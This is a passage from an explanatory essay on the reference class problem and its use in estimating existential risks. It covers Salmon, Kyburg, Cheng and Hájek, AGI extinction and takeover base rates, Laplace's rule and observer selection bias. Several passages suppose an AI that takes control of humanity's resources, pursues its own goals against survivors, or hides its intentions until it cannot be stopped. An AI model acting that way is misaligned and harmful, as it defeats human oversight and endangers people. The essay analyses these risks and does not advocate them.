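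Homogeneous classes are hard to find. Salmon required that no relevant division exist, not just that nobody know of one. The philosopher Alberto Coffa objected that no class meets this standard except in trivial cases, such as when every member has the outcome. Salmon discussed the objection at length in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa* (1974). Atoms of a radioactive element, unlike restaurants, may be an exception, because physicists know of nothing that separates the atoms that will decay this hour from the rest. Even if a class were homogeneous, nobody could confirm it, because, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out, a requirement on every possible division cannot be checked with finite data.

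In practice, people settle for a class they do not know how to divide further, so Salmon's rule leads to much the same choices as Reichenbach's. Thorn notes that if a person has a different statistic for part of a class, the class is not homogeneous, and the person must move to the narrower part. Salmon's lasting contribution is the test of relevance, which explains why only some narrow classes are worth using.

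### When classes conflict

Henry Kyburg developed a system called evidential probability to deal with conflicting classes. *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg and Teng, 2009) summarises the two ideas behind it: probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and the probability of a particular event should depend on everything we know about it. Kyburg's main technical step was to express each frequency as an interval. A narrower class overrides a broader one unless the broader class's interval lies wholly inside the narrower class's.

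Thorn illustrates this with Californians. Suppose exactly 25% of Californians have a degree, and the figure for southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%. Because that range includes 25%, Kyburg allows us to use 25% for a person from San Diego. If the figure for southern Californians were known to be between 30% and 40%, we would use that range instead. The rule also handles a class with only one member. The frequency in a class that contains only Anna's restaurant is either 0 or 1, but she doesn't know which, so her interval runs from 0 to 1. This interval contains every other interval, so it doesn't override any of them.

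But vague information about a narrower class can suggest a different figure without contradicting the broad one. If the interval for southern Californians ran from 24% to 90%, the rule would still permit 25%, even though almost the whole interval lies above it. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition allows some inferences that information about the narrower class should defeat.

If neither class contains the other, a natural answer in Kyburg's spirit is to keep the whole range between them. Flint's chance of reaching twelve would be between 40% and 60%, and Anna's chance of lasting three years between 40% and 80%. That seems modest, but it is sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, including 40% of those with a fever and 60% of those with a rash. If fever and rash occur independently among the sick, and also among the healthy, we can multiply the odds:

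1/9 × 6 × 13.5 = 9

Here the prior odds are 1/9, and the likelihood ratios are 6 for a fever and 13.5 for a rash. So 90% of patients with both symptoms have the disease, far outside the range from 40% to 60%. That range would be a good answer only if the symptoms overlapped heavily. The right answer depends on how the features combine, and we can't learn that from the two class frequencies.

*A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1991) says that Kyburg's system of evidential probability had trouble with conflicting reference classes when neither contains the other, and proposes a new scheme for such cases.

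### Choosing a class as choosing a model

The question matters to lawyers because each side in a trial can choose a class that helps its client. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants a low background risk, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company prefers to compare her with other smokers, whose background risk is higher. Jurors would dismiss an absurd class, such as sushi-eating women with blue handbags, but competent lawyers propose plausible classes that conflict.

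Cheng proposes choosing a reference class the way a statistician chooses a model. To predict students' grades from their hours of study, a statistician can fit a straight line to the data or a curve with many bends. The curve will pass closer to the points, but partly because it follows accidents in that sample, so it may do worse with new students. A very narrow class has the same fault as the curve, and a very broad class is like a line that is too simple.

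Statisticians have formulas for striking this balance. One is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. Each extra quantity adds 2 points to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than 2 points.

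Anna can use the AIC to decide where to stop dividing. Giving her town its own survival rate adds one quantity, which carries a 2-point penalty, but improves the fit by about 8.5 points. Giving the town's vegetarian restaurants their own rate adds another 2-point penalty and improves the fit by only about 0.9. By this criterion, Anna should treat the town separately but keep its three vegetarian restaurants in with the others, and so expect a 40% chance. Reichenbach's rule gave the same answer, but the AIC also gives her a reason to think that 50 cases were enough and 3 were not.

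Cheng does not claim to find the best reference class, because nobody knows how to find the best model of anything. A court doesn't need the best class, since it only has to decide which of two proposals is better. Outside a courtroom, this limits the method, because nobody has narrowed the options to two and an ingenious person can always suggest another.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thought Cheng's method workable but more complicated than necessary. He would find the features that correlate with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them with the new case. When that class has too few members, we have to combine wider classes somehow. Franklin borrows the example of Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and there are no figures for Texan philosophers, is Jones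 a millionaire? Franklin calls this problem "unsolved". We may be left arguing about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

Both methods need data. Anna could compare models because she had 1,000 restaurants and knew what had happened to all of them.

### Whether another view of probability helps

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem extends well beyond the view that probability is frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), he examined the main interpretations of probability and found a version of the problem in each one that gives any real guidance.

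The classical interpretation, for example, defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so its answers depend on how one divides up the cases. The standard illustration is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to one metre. If all edge lengths are equally possible, the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most half a metre is 1/2. But such a cube has at most a quarter of the largest face area and an eighth of the largest volume, so someone who treats areas or volumes as equally possible will answer 1/4 or 1/8.

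The logical interpretation defines probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and we then have to decide which evidence to use. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Anna's restaurant is an instance of many set-ups, including opening a restaurant and opening one in a town where most restaurants fail, and their tendencies may differ.

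Some interpretations avoid the problem. A subjectivist who allows any credences that obey the laws of probability can give Anna's restaurant 70%. Hájek called such positions "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by the number. Subjectivists who also require credences to match known frequencies have to specify which frequencies, so the problem returns.

Hájek then separated two questions. The metaphysical one is what *the* probability of an event is, given that it falls into so many classes. He thought this question rested on a mistake. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them, as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek proposed taking conditional probability as basic instead. Anna's restaurant then has a 60% chance relative to being in the region and a 40% chance relative to being in the town. It need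 not also have a probability independent of any class, just as London has no distance independent of a starting point.

Hájek conceded that his proposal does not answer the epistemological question of which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on. Anna knows that the chances are 60% relative to one description and 40% relative to another, but still doesn't know how much money to risk.

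Rational people condition on everything they know, and a common reply is that this leaves Anna no reference class to choose. But no other restaurant matches everything she knows about hers, so there is no frequency to copy. She has to judge which details matter and how they combine, and people who disagree about the reference class will disagree about that too.

Others think Hájek was too pessimistic. Thorn complains that people who treat the problem as decisive rarely do more than describe it. He also argues that Hájek's doubts about inferring single-case probabilities from frequencies depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's theory. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the problem by restating propensities in terms of causes. That would help someone who knew the causes, but people mostly turn to base rates because they don't know them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities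 in the Individual Case* (2023) sides with Hájek and concludes that switching interpretations of probability does not help, because the real task is to work out which objective facts should constrain our credences.

The 2025 paper also distinguishes making one prediction from making many. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against what happens in many groups, and correct them for the groups where they are systematically wrong. This reduces the problem across the whole set of predictions, but statistical tools alone still cannot settle the probability for one customer, and the same limit applies to a single existential risk.

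### What forecasters do

Forecasters have to choose a reference class before philosophers agree on a rule, and some classes are so natural that nobody disputes them. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described helping to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. He asked his co-authors to write down privately how long they would take to finish, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years, though he had known this when he made his own optimistic guess. He also rated Kahneman's group as slightly below average.

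Kahneman thought the class was obvious in that case, but not for a film, which could be compared with the director's earlier films or with films of the same genre. His advice, which he credited to the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, was to consult several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

Comparing several reference classes is a useful check on whether the choice of class matters, but the classes may agree only because they share most of their members. Three lists of failed doomsday predictions that all include *The Population Bomb* and peak oil are not independent sources. When the classes disagree, further reasoning has to draw on something besides the classes.

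The same textbook was central to an early argument about forecasting AI. After Kahneman's story came up on a futurist mailing list in 2005, Robin Hanson proposed applying the method to unprecedented events by collecting cases where somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and a class that is obvious before anyone looks for it. The textbook met both conditions, but Hanson's class did not, because he had made it up after the question had been raised. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of the members of Hanson's class, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember successes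 or failures according to the conclusion they favoured.

Hanson had answered the demand for near-identical cases before Yudkowsky objected to the reference class. He said that people make useful comparisons between cases that are much less alike, and that one could record other features of each prediction and use regression to adjust for them. He agreed that people can bias an outside view but thought they could bias any other analysis too.

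Yudkowsky's later condition for trusting a reference class, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, has two parts. The new case should resemble the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces should be at work in all of them, as when someone draws another ball from the same barrel. The condition doesn't tell us how to find such a class, and judging similarity requires a view about which features matter. Another forecaster later objected that even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from past years takes some judgement, such as whether to use the last ten years or only the years since one became an adult. On this view, meeting the condition is a matter of degree, and a looser class still deserves some weight, but less. That seems right, although it doesn't settle how much weight to give it.

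Disagreements about similarity lead to reference class tennis. Yudkowsky had complained in comments on LessWrong that many disputes end with each side putting the case back into its preferred class. He suspected that people first form a belief by intuition and then look for cases that resemble it. His example in the 2010 post was advanced AI. Hanson classed it with the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. taw classed it with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that people who expect business as usual will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that their class was right.

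Yudkowsky preferred to study causes and accept vague predictions. Hanson replied that causal arguments also rely on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", which leave out a great deal. He wanted to know how well people had predicted things with them in the past. Another user had already pointed out that examining the causes is often impractical. For example, a bright sixteen-year-old can't check how many protons a gold atom has, so she has to judge whose word to trust. Both replies are good. The problem with reference class tennis is that players stop explaining why their class is relevant, and the same thing can happen when they argue about causes.

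In 2021 a forecaster who had once promoted the "outside view" proposed that people stop using the phrase and name the method they actually used, arguing that the phrase had lost its meaning. He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and finding a claim weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the experiments on homework and shopping supported the use of reference classes, but that people were claiming the same support for these other practices.

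One reader who was unconvinced by the proposal said that people usually make clear which outside view they mean, and that it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Another predicted that people who liked the prestige of the old phrase would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". The proposal is still useful for the argument from failed alarms, because a person who says that a new risk is improbable "on the outside view" may have counted cases, or may only think that the risk sounds like science fiction.

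### The class of proposed existential risks

The class of proposed existential risks is not homogeneous. Among the ten well-known proposals, the only one that stands, asteroid impact, is a natural hazard, while the four that critics have refuted all concern things people might do. If we include the lava flows, exploding stars and brightening sun, the count of proposals that stand is four out of four for natural hazards and zero out of four for human-made ones. Under Salmon's rule, someone who learns that a new proposal concerns a technology therefore has good reason to stop using the share for the whole class.

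The narrower class has too few cases, though. With no successes in four, its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 49%. In the broader class, the share is 20% among the five resolved cases out of ten, and the interval runs from about 4% to 62%. Because the broader class's interval does not fit inside the narrower class's, Kyburg's rule would discard the 20% and leave only the conclusion that between none and half of the proposals about human activities are sound.

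Cheng's method does no better with so few cases. On the five resolved cases, the AIC favours separating natural from human-made hazards by about 3 points, but it was designed for large samples, and a common correction for small ones reverses the result. Adding the lava flows, the exploding stars and the sun reverses it again. The method cannot settle much when its result depends on whether these three hazards are included. All these calculations also wrongly treat the proposals as random draws.

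Narrowing the class further leaves even fewer resolved cases. Mirror bacteria and loss of control of AI both involve something nobody has yet built that could act or multiply without its makers' help. Grey goo is the only resolved case among the ten that fits this description, and critics refuted only the accidental version. A class containing only machines more capable than their makers has no past cases. Under Reichenbach's rule one would then go back to a broader class, but even the broadest class of proposed existential risks has too few resolved cases for reliable statistics. Including health scares, resource shortages and prophecies would supply plenty of cases, but they would be even less alike.

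Taken literally, part of Yudkowsky's condition is too easy to meet here. The class is so mixed that almost anything would fit, and AI differs from an asteroid no more than an asteroid differs from a famine. But the cases in the class don't share similar forces. A nitrogen fire depends on how quickly hot air loses energy, while a famine depends on harvests and birth rates.

A better defence of the class is that its members all come from human judgement. The students' essays were on different subjects too, but the same students wrote them, with the same habits of planning. Similarly, a count of failed alarms might measure how often clever people mistake an unsound mechanism for a sound one. That tendency could be fairly stable even when the mechanisms have nothing in common. This defence works only if the people who propose new risks, and the critics who examine them, resemble those of the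 past. A proposal that critics can check by calculation, like the nitrogen fire, probably belongs in a different class from a confident extrapolation like Ehrlich's, but nobody has collected enough of either kind to compare their records.

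## What probabilities do different reference classes give for the same risk?

No rule picks out one reference class for a proposed existential risk, but a forecaster can calculate the probabilities that several plausible classes imply and compare them. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He collected sets of past events that the arrival of such an AI might resemble. His estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined those sets, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

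Those figures cover extinction only. His averages for the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control were much higher, at about 16% to 26%. Some of that control could be harmless or even good for people, but some could mean a permanent loss of human power, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive. He therefore placed existential risk somewhere between the two sets of figures. He called the exercise rough and meant the numbers as a starting point. In a comment on the forum version, Freitas-Groff said his own final probabilities were higher than these priors.

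### One risk in five classes

The table shows his averages for extinction in the first fifty years after AGI arrives.

| Class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats to humanity | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
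| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions so far (none) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The species class draws on what happened to other animals as humans spread around the world. About half of megafauna species, large animals such as mammoths, died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other whose arrival had caused widespread extinction. So he also divided the 50% among the eight living great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and among about 450 primate species, which gives 0.11%, and used all three figures. He also used records of mammals that people had introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

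A reader suggested a closer comparison, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into it and thought our species might have wiped out one of about 18, a rate close to the averages he already had. He left the comparison out because the evidence was too unclear.

The class of known threats includes only threats whose probability somebody had estimated from evidence. Freitas-Groff thought its figures were probably too low for AGI, because an AI with its own goals, unlike an asteroid, could hunt down survivors. The figures could also be too high, because scientists have studied these threats closely, while AGI is more speculative.

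Product defects are a weak reference class, as he acknowledged. The entries range from the chance that recalled meat kills someone, about 2 in 10 billion, to the share of car models that makers recall within fifty years, 58.5%. It is hard to say which kind of car fault corresponds to human extinction.

### The choices behind the spread

The choice of class matters most. The average for the species class is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. Freitas-Groff gave the species class the most weight and known threats the next most, partly by intuition. Comparing his ten-year and fifty-year averages suggests that the species class carries about half of the weight, so it supplies most of the overall arithmetic mean of 3.75%. Someone who thinks the species class is irrelevant to AI would get a much lower number from the same spreadsheet.

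Using this class also requires converting the timescale of animal history to that of AI history. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so if AGI changed the world only as fast as a biological species does, it would cause roughly no extinctions in fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considered measuring time by the amount of computation performed. AGI would then get through the equivalent of human history within fifty years, and the extinctions would count in full. He split the weight between the two approaches.

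The base rate also varies by region. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had evolved alongside them. Someone who expects AI to improve suddenly would use the higher figures, while someone who expects decades of gradual adjustment would use the lower ones, so the regional figures would not settle their disagreement.

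Freitas-Groff's overall arithmetic mean was 3.75%, but his geometric mean was 0.032%, less than a hundredth as large. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of the odds, which is almost the same for small probabilities. Because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, he replaced zeros with the next smallest value. He left the zeros in for the arithmetic means in the table, which is why the AI class has a higher geometric mean than arithmetic mean.

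The geometric mean is sensible if the numbers are noisy measurements of one quantity, each of which may be too high or too low by some factor. If they come from rival theories of how the danger works, the arithmetic mean is right. For example, if a coin toss decides whether someone draws from a bag with 10% red marbles or from one with 0.001%, the chance of a red marble is about 5% (the arithmetic mean), not 0.1% (the geometric mean). Freitas-Groff's classes look more like the bags, since animal extinctions and car recalls are not two measurements of the same thing. That favours a probability nearer 4% than 0.03%, but only if one accepts his weights.

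The endpoints of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 are based on his judgement about which ways of combining the classes are reasonable. Individual entries range from zero to 67%. The fifty-year figures are also conditional on AGI arriving, so using them for the period to 2070 leaves out the possibility that it arrives late or never.

He concluded that existential risk estimates in the single or low double digits of percent are consistent with the classes, but that most of the classes don't support a probability above 50%. This conclusion seems right, though it is modest, since it allows estimates of both 1% and 15%.

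### Counting catastrophes instead of claims

A forecaster can count past disasters instead of judging past warnings. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 17 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. The earliest were the wars that unified China in the third century BC. Eleven have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. The two worst were the Black Death, which killed about 27% of humanity, and the Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15%.

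Among these events, a catastrophe ten times as deadly was roughly a tenth as common. Steinhardt used this relation to estimate a rate of 0.2% per year for catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, or about a 5% chance in the next 25 years. No event on his list since 1500 was that deadly. The worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%, so the 0.2% estimate depends on this relation as well as on the number of recorded events.

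Steinhardt did not extend the curve to events that kill 100% of humanity. Doing so gives a rate of 0.02% per year, or about a 1% chance of extinction in fifty years. But at that rate humanity should have died out about 40 times in the last 200,000 years, so either the curve bends downward before it reaches extinction or the rate was far lower before there were cities and armies. There are good reasons to expect a bend. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe that causes extinction has to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people live in, despite their attempts to respond. A plague that kills a quarter of a continent's population may burn out because so few people are left to infect. The curve also fails at the low end, where events that killed 0.1% of humanity were less than half as common as it predicts, though missing records may explain some of that.

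Steinhardt's class contains no catastrophe caused by a new technology in itself, and he concluded that novelty alone can't raise a risk far above the base rate. He suggested looking for technologies that share properties with the causes of past catastrophes, such as the ability to copy themselves or to act as a coordinated group seeking resources or power. He thought AI had several of these properties. This is a reasonable way to use the record, but it replaces the frequency of past disasters with an argument about causes, so the 2% is no longer an estimate of the risk.

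**The age of our species.** Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards have a constant annual chance *μ* of killing everyone, then the chance of surviving *T* years is

P(survival) = e^(−*μT*)

If the annual extinction rate *μ* were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The longer survival of the genus *Homo* gives a tighter bound, probably below 1 in 870,000. Over fifty years, rates of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 give extinction probabilities of about 0.06% and 0.006%.

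These figures are upper bounds on the risk from hazards our ancestors faced, not estimates of it. They are very strong evidence that natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, including kinds nobody has thought of, won't end humanity this century. They provide almost no evidence about engineered viruses or AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of the 200,000 years.

**The sizes of attacks.** Extinction has never happened, but smaller attacks have, so researchers sometimes extrapolate from the small ones to the large. They usually fit a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is

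P(deaths ≥ *x*) = (*x* / *m*)^(−*a*)

Here *m* is the smallest attack in the data and *a* controls how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Freitas-Groff used published power laws for biological attacks to estimate the chance that a given attack kills 8 billion people, which was about 1 in 90,000 for a terrorist attack and 1 in 11,000 for a wartime attack. With one terrorist attack per year, the risk from terrorism is about 0.06% over fifty years. The annual risk from wartime attacks was lower than from terrorism because he counted only six wartime attacks in two hundred years.

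This method assumes that one formula holds from the smallest attack to the death of everyone. If *m* is 10 deaths and *a* is 0.5, the chance that an attack kills 8 billion people is about 1 in 28,000. If *a* is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 220,000. The data include so few large attacks that it would be hard to tell which value of *a* is right. A power law also doesn't account for immune systems, islands or quarantines.

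The choice of formula can matter even more than the value of *a*. When Freitas-Groff extrapolated from deaths in AI incidents, a normal curve gave a probability of zero for 8 billion deaths, while a power law gave as much as 1 in 10,000 per year. None of the formulas passed a test of fit. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that even a good trendline would describe current AI, while people worry about future systems. In general, titotal thinks empirical data can inform estimates of existential risk but are mostly unreliable at the scale that matters.

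### What a record without extinctions supports

Freitas-Groff got a probability of 3.9% from the class of earlier threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction. The figure comes from a standard method for estimating the probability of an event that has not occurred in the record. The best-known version is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century.

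Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction, and that a person starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so after surviving them the person gives each value of *p* a weight in proportion to that. The probability of extinction on the next trial is the weighted average of *p*:

∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

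If extinction could happen more than once and had happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability of extinction in the next trial would be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no past extinctions, the same reasoning gives a probability of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) for extinction at some point in the next *k* trials.

The rule doesn't specify what counts as a trial. Freitas-Groff counted inventions that could have seemed to threaten extinction. His fifty-year figures imply 9 trials if each distinct category of invention counts as one, or about 81 if each invention does.

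| Trial | Trials survived | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 0.05% in the next century |
| A century since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 2,000 | 0.05% in the next century |
| A year since 1945 | 80 | 55% in the next century |
| A threatening invention | 81 | 1.2% from the next one |
| A category of threatening inventions | 9 | 9% from the next one |

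For the whole species, counting in years or in centuries gives the same answer because the record is long enough to outweigh the starting assumption. For the nuclear age, the starting assumption largely determines the answer. Treating every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely implies a 99% probability of extinction within a century, before considering any record. Eighty years without extinction lower the probability for the next century to 55%. Hardly anyone believes the starting assumption, so the 55% is not a credible estimate.

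Inventions are in between. Freitas-Groff used a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. His formula, 1/(2*n* + 2), turns the 9% into 5% and the 1.2% into 0.6%. The choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of about two, and the way of counting inventions changes it by a factor of about eight.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a related analysis of when AGI would arrive. A trial could be a calendar year, a year of work by one researcher, or an amount of computing power. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. The analysis is about timing rather than extinction, but its estimates also depend on what counts as a trial.

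A clean record rules out high rates. If each of 9 categories of invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would be 1%. For 81 inventions, a rate of 5.5% each would give the same chance of survival. But the record barely distinguishes among lower rates. Humanity would survive 81 inventions about 44% of the time if each carried a 1% risk, and almost always if each carried a risk of one in a million. The likelihood ratio between those two rates is only about 2.3, so someone who already believed either one has little reason to switch.

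This reasoning also assumes that inventions are interchangeable, so that we can learn something about our chances of surviving AI from having survived dynamite. We can probably learn a little about how resilient people are, but not much else.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Only survivors can examine the historical record, which creates observer selection bias. Ćirković and colleagues argued that if an event would certainly kill everyone, people should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on history.

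Their main illustration was a hazard, such as a supervolcano, that strikes in half of all periods and leaves survivors only one time in ten. Because worlds where it strikes mostly end up empty, it struck in only 1 period in 11, on average, in worlds that still have people. The true rate is therefore 5.5 times the rate survivors typically see.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that calculation but argues that survivors should still use the rate they see. If the hazard strikes with probability *p* in each period and people survive each strike with probability *q*, then the chance of *k* strikes in *n* periods, with survivors at the end, is

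[*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

The last factor doesn't contain *p*, so it cancels when one compares two possible values of *p*. The best-fitting value is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, as it is for a coin.

Suppose survivors find 1 strike in 11 periods, and the chance of surviving a strike, *q*, is 0.1. They want to know whether the chance of a strike in each period, *p*, is 1/2 or 1/11. Their survival alone favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1, because a world with the higher rate would probably not have survived. Given that they survived, finding 1 strike favours 1/2 by about 4 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasised. Combining the two favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

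The dispute is about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack is uninformative, because anyone who had would not be in the sample. If the researcher chose ten people when they were young and all of them reached 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's position is more like the second case, because a Martian historian who had watched Earth all along could use our survival as evidence that the hazard is rare, and we know everything relevant that the Martian knows. A reader reached the same conclusion in a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post that argues the other way. The reader imagined a biased coin and a tile that someone may paint red whenever the coin lands heads. Counting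 the heads is enough to estimate the bias, whatever colour the tile is.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom took the opposite view in 2005. They argued that if intelligent life needs more than 4 billion years to evolve, every observer will find a long safe past, even if most planets are sterilised every thousand years. Thomas replies that we learned from evidence that evolution is slow, and that its slowness and our existence together imply that our planet went billions of years without being sterilised. He expects some of his premises to be controversial, particularly those about how to reason when one doesn't know which observer one is. His argument seems the stronger one if one accepts ordinary reasoning about chances. In any case, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change their bounds.

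taw's reply in the 2009 exchange works even for people who side with Tegmark and Bostrom. Most dangers vary in scale, and survivors can observe the smaller disasters. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* describes a simulation of many worlds that suffer crises of different sizes. The average observer's history was missing existential crises, but it understated the smaller ones surprisingly little. A count of disasters like Steinhardt's is therefore fairly safe from this bias.

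The reply yields an estimate if we know how much rarer disasters become as they get larger. Under Steinhardt's relation, disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity are a hundred times as common as ones that kill everyone. If nuclear war had a 0.1% annual chance of causing extinction, a nuclear war should have killed at least 1% of humanity about once every ten years since 1945. None has, so either the chance of extinction is well below 0.1% per year or nuclear war doesn't follow the relation, perhaps because a limited exchange could escalate quickly. The reply is weaker still for dangers that give little warning, such as a virus that spreads silently or an AI that hides its intentions until it can't be stopped.

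### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They treat the usefulness of reference classes as a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent basis for predicting a coin toss. An insurer's estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Wars and revolutions are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is less like past events than any of these. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

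Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics justifies extrapolating from these to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, no comparable theory connects small failures to large ones.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such records don't show who is right, because scoring rules hardly penalise overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart would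 take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a guess counts as one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

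One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy that suits a range of estimates should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but isn't evidence that the probability is low.

A government that declines to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to pay for safety measures. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would reduce the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth buying if the probability is above 0.1% to begin with, so a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the probability were lower. Of Freitas-Groff's two averages, 0.03% would justify rejecting the measure and 4% would justify buying it.

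Another reader argued that the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to define because there is no obvious "do nothing" case. An asteroid's probability of hitting Earth is well defined if nobody intervenes, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable in the ordinary course of selling it. Two forecasters could therefore give different numbers just because they assume different amounts of safety work.

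Reporting a range is more honest than reporting one figure, and sometimes a range is enough for a decision. If the measure in the example cost $50 million, it would be worth funding at any probability above 0.005%. Both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 are above that threshold, so nobody would need to settle which reference class is right. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly argues that analysts can ask experts for more than a single probability and recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty.

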